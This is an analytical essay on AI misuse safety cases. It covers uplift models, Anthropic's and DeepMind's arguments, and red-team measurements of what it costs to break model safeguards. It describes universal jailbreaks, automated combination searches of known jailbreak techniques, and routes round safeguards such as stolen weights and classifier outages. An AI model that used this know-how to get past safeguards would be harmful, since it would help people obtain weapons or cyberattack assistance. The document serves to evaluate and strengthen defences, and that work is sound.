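Safeguards that pass a test before release can fail later, because far more people are looking for jailbreaks and some of them publish what they find. The developer in the example therefore commits to three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working as long as the assistant is in service, giving the team months to search and letting it collect jailbreaks from the internet. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer fixes the problem within one month, restricting access if necessary.

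Clymer and colleagues arbitrarily chose one month as the developer's response time, then ran a simulation to check whether that was fast enough. Novices start attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the pace possible without safeguards. With the example figures, the yearly risk rises after the jailbreak and crosses the threshold T three months later, so a developer that responds within a month acts well before then.

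The delay depends heavily on the figures. Suppose that in the invented example above, every attempt lasts exactly 63 days and can succeed only on the last day. Once the jailbreak appears, the uplift rises from 0.0105 by about 0.0013 a day until it reaches 0.0945. If T is 0.05 expected successes, the uplift crosses T after 30 days, so a developer that takes a month to respond has no margin. If novices can succeed on any day of an attempt, the uplift rises to 0.0945 immediately.

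The month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, whereas the three months in the simulation start when the safeguards fail, which leaves about two months for detection. A jailbreak on a public forum will probably be detected sooner, but one that a few people keep to themselves may not be. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, which seems optimistic, since news that the safeguards have failed might encourage more people to try.

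### Guesses behind the numbers

Four claims in the tree rest on expert assessment alone: that only route Y matters, that the test requests are representative, that the uplift model does not understate the current risk, and that the model covers the worst case. Experts also supply most of the model's inputs, while the red team supplies only E(r). The experts estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is without AI.

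Errors in these guesses matter more when the safeguards are good. Suppose the experts have overestimated novices working without AI, and each day of effort adds only 0.001 points rather than 0.005. The uplift from the unguarded model rises modestly, from 0.0945 to 0.12, but the uplift with safeguards that add a day to each request more than triples, from 0.0105 to 0.0357. The guarded uplift is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so a modest error in either can be larger than the difference.

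Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure harmful uplift in studies with human participants. Such studies could replace some of the guesses about success rates, at least for harmless stand-in tasks, but they can't show how many people will try to build a weapon or when they will give up.

The dispute over whether to count rival models also affects the baseline. The baseline in the example case is that no AI assistant is in service. If experts instead include a rival with weak safeguards, such as those that *AI Security Leaderboard* describes, p_none rises towards p_pre and the uplift of every other model shrinks towards zero, even though the world is no safer.

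Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but say that it is generally more helpful than no model. The usual way to handle uncertainty is to make each estimate cautious, but the effects of doing so multiply. If experts double their estimates of the number of attempts, the damage, the time that novices persist and the gain per day of effort, the estimated harm is 16 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry about tests that "cry wolf" in this way and burden companies for no reason.

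### Fast harms and missing attackers

The argument works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. Suppose that the novice in the invented example needs only three answers, after which he can work at the unguarded pace for the rest of his 63 days. If each answer takes him a day to get, the safeguards delay him by three days, and the uplift falls only from 0.0945 to 0.0885. To reduce the uplift much further, the safeguards would have to delay each answer by weeks.

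Some harms also happen too quickly for the one-month rule. If somebody with a universal jailbreak could do large-scale damage within days, the developer would be correcting the deployment after the damage was done. Clymer and colleagues leave this as an open question. They mention measures outside the model, such as hardening critical infrastructure, which would enter the calculation as a lower chance of success or less damage per success. Some kinds of harm have so many routes that no list of test requests covers them all. They suggest testing requests that should be particularly easy to get past the safeguards, such as malware tasks that closely resemble legitimate work, on the theory that a novice who fails at these will fail at the others.

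The weakest evidence in the tree supports the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. It consists of the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That judgement is believable for a novice with $30,000. But a state could steal the model's weights for its own reasons and run a copy without safeguards, and if the copy leaked, novices could use it too. The rest of the tree can reasonably ignore states because it is about people who ask the assistant for help, but this claim has to hold against everyone, and Clymer and colleagues do not say how a developer would show that it does. Organised groups and skilled individuals also fall outside the main argument, unless the developer can show that the assistant adds little to what they can already do.

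### Google DeepMind's version

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the example case, describes how Google DeepMind intends to argue that misuse risk is low. It proposes an inability case for models that lack dangerous capabilities and, for models that have them, a case based on stress tests of the safeguards. The second type starts from the idea that if the company's own testers cannot cause simulated harm with the model, outsiders cannot cause real harm. Shah and colleagues call this naive, because an attacker may put in far more effort than the testers. To compensate, they would tell the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosen the safeguards during the test.

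The example case handles the same worry differently. Clymer and colleagues pay red-team members well, record how long they take, and use those times directly in the uplift model. Loosening the safeguards lets a red team find more failures in less time, but makes it harder to estimate how long a novice would need against the real ones.

In the DeepMind approach, the red team attacks the argument as well as the model. It picks an assumption that the safety case's conclusion depends on, such as that the classifiers catch anyone who asks about a certain stage of weapon-making, and looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the developer decides whether the case still stands or needs more work. The example case would benefit from this. Its red teams attack the safeguards and the identity checks, but nobody is assigned to look for errors in the claims about routes and requests that experts vouch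 for.

Besides ordinary requests, Shah and colleagues also consider customers who use a fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards and thieves who steal the weights. They point out how much a model's measured abilities depend on the testers. In one study they cite, techniques including tools and step-by-step reasoning raised a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. In the uplift model, a developer whose testers missed such an improvement would set p_pre too low, and every later figure would also be too low.

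DeepMind's sketch has no threshold, claim tree or worked decision. Shah and colleagues say that red teams can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this to overall risk. They say the methods for turning stress tests into a clear number for release decisions are underdeveloped. The uplift model is an attempt to provide that number. It is easier to criticise than DeepMind's sketch, largely because it makes more specific claims.

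### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, list the misuse case among those that deal only with deployment or say little about development. In nuclear power and aviation, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Writers on frontier AI recommend safety cases because those industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that the reputation of safety cases is no reason to trust the AI versions if developers leave out the methods that earned it.

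Their own sketch covers two dangers, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, it has separate claims about what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer might start by asking why the model knows about weapons. Since the developer cannot remove every relevant text from the training data, it adds refusal training, then further guardrails for what the refusals miss. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it, and the developer documents each choice.

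The criticism doesn't fit the misuse case well after release, because continuous red-teaming, the jailbreak bounty and the one-month rule all apply to the system in service. It does fit for development, because the tree begins with a finished and dangerous model. An appendix discusses filtering the training data, and warns that this may not work because much dangerous knowledge has legitimate uses, but no claim in the tree depends on filtering. The uplift model could easily include it. In the invented example, if filtering halved the gain from the unguarded model to 0.01 points a day, safeguards that took the novice a day per request would leave the novice better off without the model, and the uplift would be zero.

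Their complaint about evidence with no argument connecting it to its claim also applies to the misuse tree, which has only claims and evidence. Sometimes the evidence is really an argument, such as the reasons why the model would not sabotage its tests. Elsewhere, "expert assessment" appears directly beneath a claim, with no reasoning for a reviewer to check.

In a paper from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Feakins and colleagues note that none of the AI safety cases they list had gone through formal peer review, which they attribute to how fast the field moves. They do credit the AI researchers with rigorous testing and think such tests could be one part of a full safety case.

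Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the misuse case, defends safety cases on other grounds in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. He expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Working on them made him notice, for instance, that a fault can be too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in deployment. On this view, a safety case can be useful even if it would not satisfy a nuclear regulator. The same discussion raises the worry that people assigned to argue that a system is safe will reason towards that conclusion. With the uplift model, a developer whose estimate is just above T could easily get below it by persuading itself that there will be eight attempts a year instead of ten, and no red team could show that it is wrong.

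## Which attackers Anthropic's 2025 safeguards case covers

Clymer and colleagues could pick convenient attackers because their developer was imaginary, but Anthropic had to pick attackers for a real model, Claude Opus 4. It released the model in May 2025 under the stricter protections it calls ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it could no longer rule this out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

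Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that customers will not get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) summarises that argument and also argues that attackers will not steal the model's weights. Anthropic chooses which attackers to cover in the deployment argument by how much the model could help them, and in the security argument mostly by how well they can break in. Both arguments leave some attackers out, and the deployment argument holds only if the security argument does.

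### Novices with months to spend

The deployment argument covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders can't tell how many such people it expects or how much money it assumes they have.

After consulting biosecurity experts, including some at Deloitte and SecureBio, Anthropic concluded that a non-expert would need weeks or months to make and use such a weapon and would have to ask the model dozens of questions. Such a person would therefore want a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak "highly effective" and designed its protections to make one hard to get. Anthropic said in its announcement that the protections do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that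 anyone can look up.

A novice might get a good plan out of the model in a day or two, then spend months carrying it out alone. Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely this is, and it "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis. It reasons that someone spending months on a project is far more likely to benefit from repeated advice than from one short exchange. That is plausible, since laboratory work goes wrong in ways that a plan doesn't anticipate.

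An appendix to the deployment report gives some reason for doubt, though. To test an expert's jailbreak, Anthropic asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied the jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet. But after only two days of access, the group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than either of the others.

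Eight people is a small group, and having a better plan does not mean someone could build a weapon. But if a good plan is most of what novices lack, the safeguards do less than the main argument suggests. In the invented example from the last section, a novice who needed only three answers lost three days out of 63. Anthropic says that its classifiers should block short exchanges too, but admits that the benefit there is less certain.

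The case is also narrower than the standard it is meant to meet, which concerns all four kinds of CBRN weapon. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so the argument that the safeguards are sufficient assumes an attacker who wants a biological weapon.

### Obstacles instead of a number

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic declined to turn that into a numerical threshold. It argued that nobody had yet shown empirically that AI can help individuals make and use these weapons, so there were no real-world statistics for estimating the risk or the expected damage.

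Anthropic set itself a qualitative standard. It must identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and put "significant obstacles" on them. When the company made its original commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it says the goal was to make this no longer true.

Anthropic considered two stricter readings of its policy, which would require a developer either to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or to have safeguards that never fail on the paths it has identified. It rejected both because the policy also requires monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if the safeguards could never fail. Its reading seems fair, but Anthropic wrote the policy, chose the interpretation and judged its own compliance. The word "significant" is also too vague for a reviewer to show that an obstacle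 is too small.

Anthropic counts anything its models add to the tools attackers had in 2023 as harm. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's poorly guarded model can't make Anthropic's uplift look smaller, which makes the standard harder to weaken.

In the report, Anthropic expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Suppose a novice has a 60-day project and 40 questions (both figures are invented). At one day in ten, a jailbreak works on six days, and he needs about seven answers on each. At one day in five, it works on 12 days, and he needs three or four answers on each. If he can save up his questions, this limit is a minor obstacle. The safeguards stop him only if he needs advice on the days in between, if the jailbreak makes the answers worse, or if somebody notices him. How much protection the limit gives therefore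 depends on the same assumption about sustained help that led Anthropic to set aside short exchanges.

### Seven ways to get help

Anthropic examines seven ways someone might get help from the model despite the safeguards. It considers a public jailbreak the most likely and gives a reason for thinking each of the others unlikely.

| How the attacker gets help | What Anthropic relies on |
|---|---|
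| Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic can notice and fix them quickly |
| Finds a universal jailbreak himself | He would have to find it well before the many people who hunt for jailbreaks and report or post them |
| Gets a private one from somebody else, for example on a black market | The seller would have to sell only to people who keep it secret, and the buyer risks detection |
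| Exploits a vetted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Vetting and monitoring |
| Steals the model's weights | Weight security |
| Uses an unguarded copy made from weights that somebody else stole | Weight security, and Anthropic noticing the copy and acting to shut it down |
| Gets help in some other way, for example through harmless-looking questions | Classifiers that also look for these |

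The reasoning about private jailbreaks is convincing when the attacker is a novice, who is unlikely to outdo the many skilled people also looking for jailbreaks. It would be weaker for an organised group that could hire some of those people and pay them to stay quiet.

One route that belongs in the last row, which is a catch-all, turned out to be open. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had this access. Many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's current label for people with basic technical training who want a known chemical or biological weapon.

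These people did not need a jailbreak because the classifier wasn't running. In 2025 Anthropic had written that it would count any period when classifier failures let harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a period when universal jailbreaks are available, and that it expected such events to be rare. It had also promised to test whether its safeguards worked consistently across products. As with the infusion pump, the deployed system had to match the evaluated one, in this case everywhere people could talk to the model. On these platforms, it did not match for eleven months.

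### Who might steal the weights

Somebody who steals the weights gets a model without the classifiers, monitoring or account bans, and can probably remove the refusals by training it further. That would give novices the unlimited, months-long access that, according to the deployment argument, they won't get. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic accordingly listed weight security among its protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

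The security standard asks for a high level of protection against most attackers. Anthropic defends against hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves out:

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack methods or by compromising an insider;
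- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks on software flaws that nobody has yet fixed;
- "sophisticated" insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised.

Anthropic classes an employee as a sophisticated insider if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and as a basic insider otherwise. The safeguards case excludes sophisticated insiders, whose access makes them the employees best placed to take the weights. Anthropic still takes measures against the attackers it excludes. For instance, a second person has to approve each request for access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them. But it doesn't claim that these measures would be enough.

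Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion that month, when it also released Opus 4. According to the change log in the policy's 2026 version, Anthropic made the change because the CBRN scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk.

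That argument doesn't work if a thief shares what he stole. One employee who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic's own list includes novices who use a stolen copy. Anthropic answers that this is unlikely and that it would find the copy and have it shut down. It might be able to shut down a website offering access to the model, but it couldn't remove files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

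### Whether the model helps states

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This is an inability argument for one class of adversary. By this reasoning, a state laboratory with its own experts would learn nothing important from Opus 4, even if Opus 4 could help a student.

The argument has the same gap as the one about insiders, because a state could lose control of weights that it stole for commercial reasons. It also assumes that states able to steal the weights don't need the model's help, but a state might have very good hackers and only mediocre biologists. Anthropic had already recognised part of this problem. Its log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced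 state programmes. A model past that threshold would have needed protections beyond ASL-3, but Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need them, so leaving states out was at least consistent with its policy at the time.

This reason is weaker for later models. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version and has extra safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 can probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also wrote that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

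Anthropic no longer claims that its strongest model is useless to capable attackers, or that its security would stop a state. It still kept the ASL-3 security controls, and gave other reasons for accepting the risk. It did not believe such states were prioritising an attempt, and it judged the risk of such access to be no higher than for other models on the market. Better protection was under development. It rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

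These reasons are weaker than the one they replace. A state's priorities can change without Anthropic noticing, and the comparison with other models repeats the disputed argument from rivals.

One could defend the original exclusion by saying that an "expert team" is not a state. The example of a well-resourced team in Anthropic's policy is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned doctorates at top universities. A major power's weapons laboratory has far more resources and might still gain little from the model. This argument may well be right, but Anthropic does not make it in the system card, and it wouldn't cover smaller states.

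States also use models as ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse by suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of them involved Fable or Mythos-class models. In a separate post, Anthropic concluded that people misusing its models for surveillance and conventional weapons already benefit from them. Most of this misuse doesn't involve the weapons that the 2025 exclusion was about, but it is evidence against assuming that states gain nothing from models weaker than Mythos 5.

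### Where the boundary is in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. For future models, it no longer lists the controls that each capability level requires. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should make and the people that argument should cover. Anthropic's system cards call the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: new weapons |
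|---|---|---|
| **What the model can do** | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Replace scarce world-leading experts, so that a well-resourced team can develop and use a new weapon with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 |
| **Whom the argument should cover** | Individual users and relatively small teams | Threat actors generally, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones |
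| **What Anthropic plans for itself** | ASL-3 protections or better | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses, plus proposals to governments for detecting such threats early |

In both rows about attackers, the policy asks for a single argument that covers use of the product and theft of the weights together. This improves on 2025, when each argument had its own list of attackers. At a further threshold, for AI that could automate the work of top research teams, the recommended argument covers users backed by the most powerful states, as well as malicious employees up to and including the chief executive.

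These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following them alone. The gap between the recommendations and Anthropic's own plan is largest for CB-2. The recommended security is roughly "RAND SL4", from a scale published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation. The scale ranks attackers in five levels: amateurs, opportunistic professionals, crime syndicates and insiders, routine operations by the leading cyber powers, and those powers' top-priority operations. SL4 security should stop most attacks of the fourth kind. ASL-3 aims to stop roughly the third kind, but it leaves out insiders with access, whom RAND includes. A developer that followed the recommendation would therefore defend against states that target it, while Anthropic promises only that its protections for CB-2 will be no weaker than ASL-3.

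Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, though it calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that it might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise in defensive biology. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. However, Anthropic found the model weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is commentary on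 the company's next risk report, the rating for new weapons was still "low", with substantial uncertainty.

CB-2 is about replacing experts, so a model can help a well-resourced team a great deal and still fall short of it. To use invented figures, if a model raised the chance of success from 10% to 15% for each of five such teams, it would add 0.25 expected successes, as many as if 25 novices had each gained one percentage point. A team's success could also do more damage than a novice's, because a new weapon may defeat existing vaccines and treatments. The policy's threshold would not capture this added risk, but an uplift model like the one Clymer and colleagues propose would.

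OpenAI divides attackers similarly. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers models that can help novices with a basic relevant technical background create known threats. The "Critical" threshold covers models that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can do the laboratory work without people. Both companies pair novices with known weapons and capable teams with new ones. A skilled person who wants a known weapon and would work faster with the model doesn't fit either pairing well. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's help to people without the necessary skills to be limited, but was uncertain how much it would speed up people who already had them.

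The policy also covers only some kinds of harm. Offensive hacking is not one of its four threat models and has no threshold, as rud.is points out, although it influenced more of the August risk report than any other subject. A boundary that depends on technical training might not suit hacking anyway. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate their attacks, and no longer in their technical skill.

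## What it costs to break a model's safeguards

Anthropic's 2025 argument works only if universal jailbreaks are hard to find. Red teams check this by measuring the cost to break, meaning the time or money an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model also uses this red-team figure. Published figures run from ten minutes to about 50 hours, and from $58 to an unknown amount above $14,200. Part of that range reflects real differences between models, and the rest comes from who attacked, what tools they had and what counted as success.

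### Four people out of 339

Before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic held a public challenge to break an earlier version of its classifiers. Participants had to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader compared each answer with the details that a model without safeguards usually gives, and participants saw their scores. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got the model to answer all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average.

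This average excludes everyone who failed. Suppose the other 335 people each worked for ten hours before giving up (an invented figure). The challenge would then have taken 3,550 hours and produced four jailbreaks, or nearly 900 hours for each. Someone working alone, who doesn't know whether they are as good as the best four, should plan on something like 900 hours. A developer should worry more about the 33 hours, because a jailbreak exists as soon as the quickest person finds it.

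Getting some of the answers did not make the rest easy. Even after getting seven, participants needed at least three more hours to get the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. An attacker outside the challenge has no grader to point out wrong or incomplete answers, so his task is harder.

Anthropic lists several other differences between the challenge and real use that could make the safeguards easier to break. The classifiers it planned to deploy were smaller than those in the challenge and had to wrongly block fewer honest requests, so they might be easier to beat. A real attacker may need answers to questions that are easier to get answered than those in the challenge, which was about chemical weapons, a subject the launch classifiers did not cover. Few models had such classifiers at the time, so red-teamers had little practice against them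 and would probably improve, as would the defenders.

As a partial check on the new classifiers, Anthropic replayed attacks from earlier testing that had extracted substantial detail. The launch candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This test gives little evidence about attacks designed against the new classifiers. Anthropic's red-teaming before launch found several new jailbreaks, most of which produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model, and the company says it found effective fixes.

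Anthropic also buys jailbreaks. In 2025 its bounty paid from $1,500 to $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. Anthropic calculated that $26,000 for 50 hours of work comes to $520 an hour, but that rate applies only to someone who is sure to succeed and earn the top payment. With the invented figures above, four top payments spread over 3,550 hours come to about $29 an hour, a much weaker incentive for a skilled person to take part.

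According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the maximum bounty had risen to $35,000 by March 2026. The increase might mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find. Outsiders can't easily check, because participants must sign an agreement not to disclose jailbreaks, including ones Anthropic has already fixed.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has its own specialists attack models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the older system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the newer one.

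The expert broke the older system with a jailbreak that was already public, whereas the team had to invent one for the newer system. The gap between ten minutes and seven hours is therefore roughly the difference between copying a jailbreak and discovering one. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, particularly if different companies built them. The institute found that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks. The safeguards on open-weight models, which users can remove themselves, also failed very quickly.

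A single model can be hard to break in one domain and easy in another. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few areas. Making a model more capable doesn't seem to help much. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks on them succeeded. A developer therefore can't assume that a figure for biology holds for hacking, or that a more capable successor will be at least as hard to break.

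By the end of 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, and it kept finding them in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks that the model carried out as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In May 2026 The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

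The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and dealt with the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

In 2026, the red team needed six hours to break OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests, compared with ten minutes for harms outside biology on the model in the talk. If the figures are comparable, OpenAI's cyber safeguards are much stronger than most safeguards outside biology used to be. The improvement may be even larger than the increase in time implies, because the red team's tools have probably improved too.

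All of these times are for experts. The institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop such an attack, though it gives no figure. The experts' times are therefore conservative estimates for a safety case about novices, as long as novices have to develop the attack themselves.

### Fifty-eight dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measures in dollars what it costs to break a model's safeguards. It collected known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together. The test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

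| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert tries | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the red-teamer's combinations worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. An expert would therefore spend less than $58 on requests, though the expert's pay would add to the cost. Costs for a particular domain are higher than the overall figures, because an attacker who wants help with hacking can't use a jailbreak that works only on chemistry. They range from $102 for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 to $581 for cyber on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found no working jailbreaks for biology on any of the four models.

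FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a working jailbreak by multiplying the price of one request, the number of requests needed to test a candidate, and the number of candidates an attacker tries before one works. It assumes the attacker saves money by first trying each candidate on eight requests and dropping it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on about 100 requests, enough to be confident that a jailbreak is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes.

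Suppose, using invented figures, that a request costs 4 cents, that one candidate in 20 passes the quick check, and that one in 50 turns out to be universal. The quick check takes 8 requests, and each candidate that passes needs another 95, so the average is about 13 requests per candidate. Testing 50 candidates, which would yield one universal candidate on average, takes about 640 requests and costs about $26.

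The dollar figures depend a lot on the assumed attacker. Without the quick check, the cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber safeguards rises from $581 to about $6,200. The ranking varies less, with Grok 4.5 the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest at every setting FAR.AI tried.

FAR.AI also raises the estimate when the successful candidates resemble each other, which is harder to justify. The rationale is that ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness, but someone who tries candidates in random order will, on average, find a working one just as soon whether or not the working ones are alike. The resemblance matters more to the developer, who may be able to fix all ten at once.

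The $58 covers only requests to the model, not the attacker's time or the cost of building the toolkit, which FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has. For attackers without the toolkit, FAR.AI offers the figures as a comparison between models, not as a price. The gap between $58 and Anthropic's $26,000 bounty doesn't show that one company's safeguards are 450 times as strong as another's, because the bounty mostly pays for human labour.

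### What finding nothing proves

If 0.3% of FAR.AI's combinations would break a model, the chance that 1,000 independent random tries all fail is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. So when all 1,000 tries fail, FAR.AI can say with 95% confidence that no more than about three in 1,000 of its combinations work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tries. The 500 expert tries don't tighten the bound, since the red-teamer did not choose them at random.

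The toolkit allows more than 100 million valid combinations, and three in 1,000 of those would be more than 300,000. The result is consistent with Claude Fable 5 having no universal jailbreak anywhere in the toolkit, and also with it having hundreds of thousands.

The $14,200 comes from the same rule, using three successes in place of zero. This figure is the same for every model and domain where the search failed, and it depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If FAR.AI had made half as many failed tries against the same safeguards, the floor would have been about half as high. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nonetheless describes the cost of finding a jailbreak in these models as "above $14,200 and rising".

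The floor is a bound on the average cost, so some attackers could spend less, although FAR.AI's explanation suggests that every attacker would have to spend that much. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker needs about 333 tries on average, but about one attacker in four will succeed within the first 100.

The bound also applies only to this way of searching. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to decide what to try next, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. It also tested the models only in chat, while the AI Security Institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on agent tasks too.

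The search method can matter a lot, as the results for GPT-5.5 show. FAR.AI tried random and expert combinations and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber, a couple of months after the institute had found one in six hours. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in the meantime, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger version. But a skilled team that adapts its attacks could also succeed where 1,500 fixed combinations fail.

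In an Anthropic study before its public challenge, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers close to an unguarded model's. In the challenge, four people got the model to answer every question, though they may have faced different classifiers from the red-teamers, and the pass mark was lower than an unguarded model's usual score.

FAR.AI's software also missed some jailbroken answers. When the team checked a sample by hand, the software had failed to flag 24% of the answers that people considered jailbroken, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the answers from every biology jailbreak, even one that worked every time would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The miss rate can't be that high for all of them, since ten of the expert combinations counted in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the missed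 answers may partly explain why random search found none in biology.

FAR.AI fairly calls its test a minimum standard. Cheap, known attacks can beat the safeguards of a model that fails. The developer of a model that passes can claim that this kind of attack is unlikely to work, but needs other evidence about attackers who adapt.

### Finders and copiers

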